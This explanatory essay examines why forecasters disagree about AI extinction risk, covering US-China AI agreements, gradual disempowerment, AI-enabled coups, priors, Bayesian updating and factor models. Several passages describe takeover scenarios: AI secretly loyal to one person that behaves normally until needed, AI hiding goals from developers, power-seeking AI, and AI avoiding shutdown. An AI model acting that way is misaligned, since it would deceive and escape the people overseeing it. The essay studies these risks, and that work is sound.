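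No American or European law binds China, but in September the US and Chinese governments agreed to open a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides kept to that, Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, in which drone fleets escalate into a world war, would be less likely.

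So far the agreement requires little of either side, because neither has promised to build anything more slowly. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in the same week, the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and Trump told the summit that his country opposes any global regulation that would control AI. A channel for incidents is worth having because it could prevent a misunderstanding. But pessimists care most about whether either government would accept a limit that it suspected the other of breaking, and that remains untested.

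### Losing control without an attack

The four steps assume that there is a danger to notice and that the people in charge want to stop it. Two well-known scenarios don't make these assumptions, and neither requires a cyberattack or an AI with a hidden goal.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies can ignore its citizens more safely than one that taxes their wages. The effects reinforce each other, since companies with more economic power can shape laws and public opinion in ways that speed up the replacement. Kulveit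 and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way, even if nobody chose that outcome.

The main objection is that people would see it happening and still have votes, property and capable AI advisers. If every AI system does what its user wants, people could ask their systems how to protect their interests and then vote accordingly. Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Many are undemocratic, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government loses one reason to listen to its citizens. It is weaker evidence that they could survive the loss of nearly all those reasons at once. AI advisers also can't make competing companies or countries cooperate.

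In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route, in which AI helps a few people seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could remove that need in three ways. A head of state might automate the army and government with systems that openly obey only him. Someone at an AI company might train systems to be secretly loyal to himself and to behave normally until he needs them. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons.

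Solving alignment would not prevent a coup, because a coup needs AI that does what its leader wants. The agreement between Trump and Xi would not prevent one either, since the human involved in a military decision might be the one leading the coup. The strongest objection is that a plotter would first need automated forces powerful enough to defeat everyone else. Building them takes time, during which legislators, officers and rival companies could object or build their own AI. Davidson and his co-authors answer that governments may automate their forces anyway to keep up with other countries, and that safeguards against misuse must be in place before then. They want companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties and to share powerful abilities among several groups that can check each other.

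Gradual disempowerment may never produce an event alarming enough for people to agree that there is a danger. In a coup, the danger might be obvious, but the people responsible for acting on it may be the ones causing it. The controls in the White House accord concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical threats and on models that gain unintended access to computers, and neither gradual disempowerment nor a coup fits those categories.

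### How far this is a separate disagreement

Much of the disagreement about whether institutions would act in time comes from disagreements about takeoff speed and alignment. If each warning has a 41% chance of producing lasting action, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93% in a takeoff slow enough for five separate warnings, but only 41% in a takeoff so fast that there is just one. Two people with the same opinion of governments could therefore expect very different results because they disagree about speed. Disagreement about alignment has a similar effect, since an AI that hides its goals well gives fewer warnings.

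But this calculation assumes that each warning is an independent chance to act. Noticing and agreeing may well improve with practice, whereas a rivalry between two countries can block every attempt for the same reason. Suppose the first three steps each have an 80% chance per warning, but the fourth depends on whether the rivals can trust each other enough to keep a deal, and that this doesn't change between warnings. If there is an 80% chance that they can, five warnings give a 78% chance of lasting action. If there is only a 20% chance, five warnings give 19%, and even a hundred would not raise it above 20%.

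Past cases suggest that how quickly companies and governments act varies a great deal, even when warnings are slow and clear. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible, for which industry was developing substitutes. Governments adopted a treaty on climate change in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Restricting AI looks more like cutting fossil fuels, because AI is extremely valuable and each country fears falling behind, though cheap safeguards such as incident reports seem closer to the ozone case.

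The 2023 forecasting study suggests that whether companies and governments would act in time matters mainly to pessimists, since an international halt to AI development would roughly halve the concerned group's estimate of the risk and barely change the skeptics'. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction even if institutions fail could become much more cynical about governments and still be optimistic about avoiding existential catastrophe.

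## Different starting assumptions about evidence and base rates

A forecaster who barely reacts to news about hacking, alignment or treaties may base their estimate on more general assumptions. Optimists and pessimists might disagree about how often the world changes drastically, or about what counts as evidence that it will. That disagreement would affect their views on alignment, biological weapons, takeoff speed and institutions.

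Rosenberg and colleagues considered different starting assumptions as the last of four explanations for the gap between skeptics and the concerned group in their 2023 study, and found signs that they contributed. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. They reasoned that people should expect trouble once AI is much more capable than they are. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that skeptics generally think the world is better at withstanding disasters.

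### Choosing what to compare AI with

Each group picked a different reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new event is. Skeptics can point to powerful technologies that spread slowly. Arvind Narayanan also expects AI to transform the world, but over "decades, not months or years", as he tells Mounk in the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

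Optimists can also point to earlier predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation and global warming as dangers that people expected to destroy civilization but that have not done so. This record justifies less confidence than it seems to. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has failed to happen n times in a row, gives 1/(n + 2). After five failed predictions, the chance that the sixth comes true is one in seven, or 14%. It would take 998 failures to reach 0.1%, the median skeptic's starting estimate. The rule assumes that every possible rate of success was equally likely at the outset. Someone who thinks civilization is tougher than that will get a lower answer, but mostly because of that belief, since five cases are so few. The record also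 could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down.

The comparison with other species has problems too. Humans build, train and test AI systems before releasing them, a kind of control that mammoths never had over humans. Many animal species have also done well alongside humans.

One concerned participant argued that nobody should start out extremely confident, because different reference classes point to different priors. A prior is the probability someone gives before considering a particular piece of evidence. Suppose Ann still puts catastrophe at 20%, but Ben now puts it at 0.2%. If each gave the other's view a 10% chance of being right, Ann's estimate would fall to about 18% and Ben's would rise to about 2.2%. The gap would shrink only from 19.8 to 15.8 percentage points, but the ratio of their estimates would fall from 100 to about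 8. Someone can keep an estimate as low as Ben's only if they are almost certain that the pessimists are wrong.

### Arguments with many steps

The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Skeptics replied that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. If catastrophe requires five things to happen and each has a 40% chance, the chance of all five is about 1%.

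A concerned participant with the pseudonym Yael countered that survival also requires many things to go right. If there are five of them and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving and a 67% chance of catastrophe. The arithmetic is correct both times, but a list of steps to catastrophe tends to understate the risk because it usually describes one route and leaves out others. A list of conditions for survival may include some that people could do without, so it tends to overstate the risk. The steps also affect one another, since an AI clever enough to hide its goals is more likely to win a conflict.

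Skeptics are also distrustful because, as another concerned participant summarized their case, long arguments that rely on vague concepts such as "intelligence" and lack direct evidence have often turned out to be wrong. This is also a reference class, but of arguments rather than technologies. It explains why the skeptics would react strongly to a demonstration that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, even though they had already heard the theory.

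### The same evidence with different priors

Even if Ann and Ben agreed completely about what each new piece of evidence meant, they could remain far apart for a long time. Under Bayes' rule, a person updates by multiplying:

- odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose Ann and Ben see a series of independent warnings, such as an AI that conceals a goal from its developer for months, and agree that each has a likelihood ratio of 5.

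| Warnings so far | Ann | Ben | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.2% | 19.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 56% | 1.0% | 54.6 | 56 |
| 2 | 86% | 4.8% | 81.4 | 18 |
| 3 | 97% | 20% | 76.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 86% | 13.6 | 1.2 |

After three warnings, Ben reaches the estimate Ann started with, but by then she is almost certain of catastrophe. Their estimates eventually converge, but the gap in percentage points first grows to four times its original size, even though neither has made a mistake or ignored any evidence.

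Good news narrows the gap in percentage points much sooner. Three findings that are each five times more likely if no catastrophe is coming would lower Ann's estimate to 0.2%, where Ben started, and Ben's to 0.0016%. Their estimates would then differ by about 0.2 percentage points, but Ann's would be about 125 times Ben's.

Real forecasters don't always agree on the likelihood ratio, or even on whether evidence is good or bad news. Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 participants how their worry about existential catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way. Optimists and pessimists were each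 split on this, so a person's prior alone doesn't determine which way they would update.

No evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host and former investment banker (not the Princeton computer scientist), who gives that estimate. Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and sees a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050. But he says the chance of doom by then is "literally zero", partly because companies and their AI systems will keep one another in check. He also says in its defense that most people and all economists agree with him. Someone could accept every pessimist claim about the speed of AI progress and still hold his view.

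### Whether peers change their minds

For each group in the 2023 study, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic's estimate was 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their views on AI risk and 0.02% if they did not. The median concerned participant's estimate was 6% if at least three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates and 32% if they did not.

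Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations: people may defer to their peers, or they may treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely. It is a sensible way to reason, since nobody can list in advance everything that might be discovered by 2030, and if several careful people all become more worried, they have probably learned something.

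But the same reasoning should apply to well-informed people in the other group, and the skeptics mostly didn't apply it. Seven of the nine who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently and had not been convincing so far. The concerned group's median, however, was 28% if the superforecasters changed their views and 17% if they did not. So shared information can explain the result only in combination with trust. People expect to learn from those whose judgment they respect, and they tend to respect people who reason as they do.

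Part of the skeptics' result also has a simpler explanation. Most skeptics in the study were superforecasters, so when they considered whether superforecasters would change their minds, they were partly predicting their own future views. Researchers could separate deference from shared information by showing participants the evidence that had changed their peers' minds. If the peers' opinions still influenced participants after that, deference would be the better explanation.

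Agreement within a group is weaker evidence than it looks. If any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a group of 11 is about as reliable as the average of two people who made up their minds independently.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Pessimists sometimes suspect that optimists haven't encountered the case for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for evidence of this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew the concept better tended to agree less that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

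Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but worry could equally have led people to read the research. About ten respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those had come through the fellowship that funded the survey. They would know the vocabulary and be worried whichever came first. Knowing a field's terms is also weak evidence that its claims are true, since people who can explain a horoscope are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology. And the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. An optimist could argue from this, just as weakly, that those respondents worry because they don't understand current systems.

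An experiment within the survey gives better evidence about causes. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's views. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. But the skeptics in the forecasting study learned the other side's arguments well and still hardly changed their views, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain much of their disagreement.

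### Design and emergence

Field's respondents fell roughly into two camps. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar division among guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technology executives. They used language models to split guests' arguments about AI into premises and conclusions. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for conflicting premises. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other.

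Koçak and colleagues traced each conflict to its roots, the disagreements that would remain even if the guests resolved all the others. On average, 40% of the roots concerned what causes what, 26% what will happen, 19% present facts, and 11% values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final.

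Koçak and colleagues summarize the split as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, so they expect it to lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists tend to see it as something that develops abilities and goals nobody planned. Training has elements of both, because developers choose what to reward but not what the system learns from it.

The study describes what guests said in public, which may differ from their private reasons, and Fridman's guests are not a random sample of experts. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. But even perfect extraction would not show why a guest accepts a premise. A guest who says AI will improve gradually may have studied the technology closely, or may just assume that most things change gradually. The study would count either as a forecast, so it can't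 separate particular disagreements about AI from the general assumptions behind them.

Across all the topics Koçak and colleagues examined, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47, which suggests that optimists rely on chains of reasoning too. If people should be suspicious of long arguments, both sides have reason to doubt their own.

### Whether the estimates mean anything

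Narayanan and Kapoor make a more radical criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, written in 2024 and reissued in October 2026. In a new preface on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they say that the probabilities people give do not come from "a validated model or method". They support forecasting in general and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead.

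They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is past cases, which car insurers use, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency, but no comparable theory covers AI and the people who govern it. The third is personal judgment, which we would normally check against the forecaster's record.

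Narayanan and Kapoor show that we can't tell from a forecaster's track record whether she exaggerates rare dangers. If one forecaster always gave the true probability and another did the same but never went below 1%, the second would rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. Yet each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the first would score better, even under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is relatively sensitive to such errors. Under that rule, the penalty for giving zero probability to an event that happens is also infinite, so an unsure forecaster may prefer to guess high. The problem affects superforecasters as much as AI experts, although Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose.

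Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. But they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and object only that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too poorly grounded to justify restricting what people may do. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answered that stating probabilities, even for unique events, makes it possible to see who predicts AI progress accurately. That works for events within a few years but helps much less with extinction, because people who predict near-term events well may not predict extinction well.

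In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. They also examine only the reasons estimates might be too high, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for legislators, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Their own forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* also relies on comparisons with past technologies, though they call it the median outcome and give no probabilities.

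Others doubt that the exact number matters. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are justified if there is a 1% chance that within a decade we will develop a technology humanity might not survive. Several skeptics in the forecasting study would probably agree, since they considered even their own low estimates worryingly high. But the argument works only if there is reason to believe that the chance is near 1% and not one in a million.

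A new project may eventually provide better evidence. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock is helping to run the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and may learn about the larger ones from them, as astronomers learn about large asteroids from small ones. The AI forecasters currently put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A pessimist who expects the first AI able to defeat everyone to behave unlike earlier AIs will doubt that small losses are good evidence about the largest one.

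### One assumption behind several disagreements

If a general assumption shapes someone's views on all four cruxes, adding up the cruxes can be misleading. Suppose Ann and Ben each think that catastrophe requires four conditions. Ann gives each condition a 67% chance and Ben gives each 21%, so Ann puts the chance of catastrophe at about 20% and Ben puts it at about 0.2%. They seem to have four moderate disagreements, each contributing a factor of about three. But Ben may have the same reason for all four of his numbers, which is that he thinks drastic things rarely happen. Evidence that changed his mind about that would raise all four, while evidence about a single condition might leave the other three unchanged.

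People may also start with a total and work backward. Someone who feels that the total risk can't be more than 0.2% may choose answers to the narrower questions that multiply to about that. If we then convinced this person that alignment is very hard, they might decide that institutions will respond better than they had thought, and their total would barely change. In that case, we couldn't rely on their stated reasons to predict what would change their estimate.

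Calculations from such answers can therefore describe how optimists and pessimists reason, but they can't show how dangerous AI is. To measure how much disagreement the four cruxes leave unexplained, researchers would have to ask both groups to assume the same answers to all four at once, then compare their estimates. The 2023 study did not do this, so the amount is unknown.

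## Dividing the gap among the remaining disagreements

Even without a study that fixes every crux at once, we can break each person's estimate into steps and compare the steps. A crux accounts for a large share of the gap if the two people's numbers for that step are far apart. But "share" has several reasonable meanings that can give different answers for the same two people.

### Factor models

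Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build their estimate from four probabilities. The first, p1, is the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within some period. Given that, p2 is the chance that it takes over the important decisions, p3 is the chance that its goals then conflict with human flourishing, and p4 is the chance that goals which start out right go wrong later and can't be corrected. Doom means extinction or permanent disempowerment:

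- p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

This equals p1 × p2 × [p3 + (1 − p3) × p4], where the part in brackets is the chance that the goals are wrong at some point. The table shows four of their nine scenarios, with the value of the bracketed part for each.

| Scenario | AI arrives | AI takes over | Goals wrong at some point | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 75% | 19% |
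| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 65% | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 19% | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 19% | 0.38% |

Doom is 40 to 50 times as likely in each of the top three scenarios as in the last, Nothing Ever Changes, but for different reasons. Radically Agnostic differs from Nothing Ever Changes most on whether AI takes over, while Machines of Loving Grace differs most on whether AI arrives. Grok Will Know Better and Nothing Ever Changes have the same 19% chance of wrong goals, so alignment explains none of the gap in doom between them.

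Growiec and Prettner chose these values to match published totals and know of nobody who has asked experts for the four probabilities. But people have estimated probabilities for a similar chain. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel, to review the report. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same steps, and Carlsmith gives their May 2023 medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

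| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive versions that will | 40% | 58% | 75% | 15% |
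| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 50% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 30% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.21% | 44% | 0.41% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.4% |

These numbers are several years old, and Carlsmith had raised his total to over 10% by May 2022, but they are still useful for seeing where people differ. Carlsmith's product is about 25 times the superforecasters', and the largest difference is on whether humanity would lose power, where his number is eight times theirs. The superforecasters thought alignment was harder than he did. If he had adopted their 58%, his product would have risen to about 7.5%, widening the gap.

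Kokotajlo and Garfinkel differ most on alignment, by a factor of five. But Kokotajlo and the superforecasters are fairly close on alignment and differ by a factor of 19 on whether humanity would lose power. So the main disagreement between a pessimist and an optimist depends partly on which optimist we choose. The last step is only partly a forecast, because it involves judging how bad a future with AI systems in power would be. Carlsmith regards that as largely a philosophical question.

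### An invented pair

Suppose Ann and Ben both think that catastrophe requires a fast takeoff, misaligned AI and a failure of institutions to stop it. The numbers in the next table are invented, but their totals match the final medians in the 2023 forecasting study, 20% and 0.12%. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Crux | Ann | Ben | Ratio | Share of log gap | Ann's fall with Ben's number | Ben's rise with Ann's number | Average over all orders |
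|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 80% | 20% | 4 | 27% | 15.0 | 0.36 | 5.97 |
| Misalignment | 50% | 5% | 10 | 45% | 18.0 | 1.08 | 7.83 |
| Institutional failure | 50% | 12% | 4.2 | 28% | 15.2 | 0.38 | 6.08 |
| Total | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 100% | 48.2 | 1.82 | 19.88 |

Ann's estimate is 167 times Ben's because 4 × 10 × 4.2 is about 167. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so they provide a simple way to divide the gap:

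- share of a crux = log(Ann's number / Ben's number) / log(Ann's total / Ben's total)

Misalignment gets log 10 / log 167, or 45%.

In percentage points, how much of the gap comes from misalignment depends on who changes their mind. If Ann adopted Ben's number for misalignment, her estimate would fall from 20% to 2%, closing 18 of the 19.9 points between them. If Ben adopted Ann's, his would rise from 0.12% to 1.2%, closing only about 1.1 points. Both changes are tenfold, but Ann starts much higher. Her other two numbers multiply to 40%, so the 45-point difference over misalignment changes her estimate by 0.45 × 40, or 18 points. Ben's other two multiply to 2.4%, so the same difference changes his estimate by only 1.08 points.

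The separate effects also don't add up to the gap. Ann's three falls total 48.2 points, more than twice the gap, and Ben's three rises total 1.82 points.

### Averaging over orders

Banks face the same problem when a forecast of loan losses changes from one year to the next. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe how analysts replace the old inputs with new ones one at a time and record the change at each step. The changes always add up to the total, but each input's share depends on the order of replacement. One method they examine averages the results over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value (Shapley, 1953). This removes the dependence on order but is practical only for a fairly small number of inputs.

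We can replace Ben's numbers for the three cruxes with Ann's, one crux at a time, in six different orders. Replacing misalignment adds 1.08 points in the two orders where it comes first, 18 in the two where it comes last, 4.32 when it comes second after takeoff, and 4.5 when it comes second after institutions. The average is 7.83 points, or 39% of the gap. Takeoff accounts for 30% and institutions for 31%. Starting from Ann's numbers gives the same amounts with the signs reversed.

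*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) describes four attractive properties of this average. The contributions add up to the total, cruxes that always have the same effect get the same amount, and a crux that never has any effect gets nothing. If two quantities are added together, each crux's contribution to the sum is the sum of its contributions to the two quantities. The Shapley value is the only method with all four properties. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that it has several versions, which differ in how they treat an input that hasn't yet changed. The calculation for Ann and Ben uses the simplest version, which gives that input the other person's number.

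If we apply the same method to logarithms, every order gives the log shares in the table. The two sets of shares therefore differ only because one divides a ratio and the other divides a difference in percentage points.

Neither set predicts how far apart Ann and Ben would be if they settled one question. They would be 1.9 points apart if they agreed that the chance of misalignment was 5%, and 18.8 points apart if they agreed on 50%. Ann's estimate would be about 17 times Ben's in both cases. The 5% case resembles the forecasting study's result for a solution to alignment, which also left the groups 1.9 points apart.

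### Adding a cyber step

Now suppose catastrophe also requires that computer security fails to prevent it. Ann gives this a 90% chance and Ben gives it 60%. Her estimate of catastrophe falls to 18% and his to 0.072%, so the ratio between them grows from 167 to 250. The cyber step accounts for log 1.5 / log 250, or about 7% of the new log gap.

If they then agreed on either number, the ratio would return to 167. The gap would stay at 17.9 points if they settled on 90% and fall to 11.9 if they settled on 60%. An answer in the defenders' favor therefore lowers Ann's estimate noticeably but does not change the other three disagreements.

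This result holds only if neither of them thinks a catastrophe would require hacking. For the cyber step to account for as much of the gap as misalignment does, Ben would have to lower his estimate from 60% to 9%. The cyber answer would also account for more than 7% of the gap if it changed their views on takeoff speed or institutions, though part of that effect would be counted under those cruxes.

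### Biology as a separate route

A person who uses AI to make a biological weapon doesn't need a fast takeoff or a misaligned AI. Biological risk therefore belongs outside the chain. If the chain has a chance a of causing catastrophe and biology independently has a chance b, then:

- total = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b), which is about a + b when both are small

For b, we can use two of the invented extinction risks from the earlier example of biological uplift. Ann takes the highest, 1.1% by 2100, and Ben takes the lowest, 0.0022%. Ann's total rises from 20% to 20.9%, and Ben's barely changes. Biology therefore adds less than a percentage point to a gap of about 20 points.

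Biology matters more if Ben changes his mind. If he accepted Ann's 1.1% for biology, his total would rise tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, and her estimate would then be only 17 times his. In ratio terms, this has as large an effect as agreeing about misalignment. Biology also matters more if alignment turns out to be easy. With Ben's number for misalignment, Ann's chain gives only 2%, and biology would make up about a third of her remaining 3.1%. For mass death, biology could dominate the disagreement from the start, as the same earlier example showed.

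### Which rankings hold

When the steps simply multiply, every measure in Ann and Ben's table ranks the cruxes in the same order, because the crux with the largest ratio always has the largest effect. The measures differ only in the size of the share they give each crux.

Misalignment still ranks first if we double or halve any one of the six numbers, capped at 100%. Changing two at once could displace it. For example, institutions would rank first if Ann halved her chance of misalignment to 25% and doubled her chance of institutional failure to 100%. The order of takeoff and institutions means little, because it reverses if Ben's chance of institutional failure is 13% instead of 12%. The cyber step stays last unless Ben's number for it falls below 22.5%.

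Those tests keep Ben's general outlook the same, but another optimist could reach 0.12% for different reasons. Suppose Eve assigns 20% to a fast takeoff, 30% to misalignment and 2% to institutional failure. Institutions would account for 63% of the log gap between her and Ann, and misalignment for only 10%, even though her total is the same as Ben's.

The division also depends on how we split the chain into steps. Suppose we split misalignment into two steps, an AI having the wrong goals and developers failing to notice, and Ann's number for each is 3.2 times Ben's. Each step would then account for 22% of the log gap, and institutions would have the largest share at 28%, though nobody's opinion had changed. Mei and Lin warn that grouping different changes together can hide what happens within the group, while splitting them too finely can make the method impractical. The number of combinations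 to calculate rises from eight with three cruxes to 1,024 with ten.

The invented chain also has no separate step for whether a misaligned AI could kill nearly everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues list that question among four key sources of disagreement in their study, along with how long AI will take to far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how well society will respond. Ben may have included his doubts about it in his 5% or his 12%. If so, some of the gap attributed to alignment or institutions in the table comes from disagreement about how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone.

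### When the steps depend on one another

A natural objection to multiplying the steps is that they aren't independent. A fast takeoff leaves less time to find bad goals, for example, so it makes misalignment more likely. Multiplication is still correct if each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- P(T and M and I) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(I | T and M)

Here T is a fast takeoff, M is misalignment and I is institutional failure. People may mistakenly use their overall probability of misalignment in the formula when they should use its probability given a fast takeoff. Suppose Ben thinks a fast takeoff has a 20% chance, and that misalignment has a 17% chance if takeoff is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. His overall chance of misalignment is then 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5%. Using that 5% with his 12% for institutional failure gives a total of 0.12%, but the correct calculation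 is 0.2 × 0.17 × 0.12, or about 0.41%, so he would underestimate his own risk by a factor of 3.4. Carlsmith mentions this source of error, noting that people may find it hard to properly imagine that the earlier steps have come true.

Conditional probabilities give the correct total but don't determine how to divide the gap. We can also put misalignment first in the chain. Ben's probability of misalignment is then 5%, and his probability of a fast takeoff given misalignment is 3.4% / 5%, or 68%. Suppose Ann thinks misalignment and a fast takeoff are unrelated, so her probabilities are 80% and 50% in either order.

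| Order of the chain | Ratio on takeoff | Ratio on misalignment | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff first | 4 | 2.9 | 11.8 |
| Misalignment first | 1.2 | 10 | 11.8 |

Neither Ann's beliefs nor Ben's change between the two rows, yet takeoff is the larger disagreement in one and almost disappears in the other. Averaging over replacements within one chain doesn't solve this, because reordering the chain changes the numbers. Mei and Lin recommend combining inputs that can't sensibly change separately. Ann and Ben would then have a single disagreement, accounting for a factor of 11.8, about whether AI becomes both very capable very quickly and misaligned.

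*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) describes a version of the Shapley value for inputs that depend on one another. But that version divides up how much an outcome varies as the inputs vary, which doesn't explain why two particular people disagree. No division among the steps would reveal a common cause either, such as a general belief that drastic change is rare.

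### When there are several routes

Carlsmith acknowledges that multiplying the probabilities of his steps gives a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen even if some of the steps were false. He would add a percentage point or two for that. He also suspects that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so that adding steps tends to lower the total. To check for this, he rewrote his argument with three steps and then as a list of reasons we might survive. He still got about 5%, though he had the original answer in mind.

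The superforecasters' numbers suggest the problem can be real. Their medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median for all six being true was 1%. Part of that difference could arise because a product of medians isn't generally the median of the products. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% was also well above the 44% implied by his estimates for the steps.

Starting from survival, as Yael did, can produce the opposite bias. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers a civilization facing N independent threats, where every possible probability of surviving each threat is initially equally likely. The chance of surviving all of them is then 1/2^N. For five threats, that is about 3%, which puts the chance of catastrophe at about 97%. Someone equally ignorant about five steps that are all required for catastrophe would put its chance at about 3%. The estimates differ this much only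 because the problem is described differently, so neither deserves much trust without evidence about the particular steps.

Optimists can have several arguments for their conclusion too. Koçak and colleagues found that Yann LeCun supported his view that catastrophic risks are manageable with three parallel lines of argument, while Roman Yampolskiy's case that AI can't be controlled relied on one. If one of LeCun's arguments failed, another might still support his view. Only 118 of the podcast guests' 1,943 conclusions rested on more than one line of argument. A published argument may therefore leave out some of the speaker's reasons for believing its conclusion.

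Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue against multiplying the same list of factors for every kind of AI catastrophe. For instance, people can misuse an AI with little autonomy to do severe harm, whereas a takeover by a misaligned AI may depend on its autonomy. They prefer to trace each route to catastrophe separately and ask what could block it.

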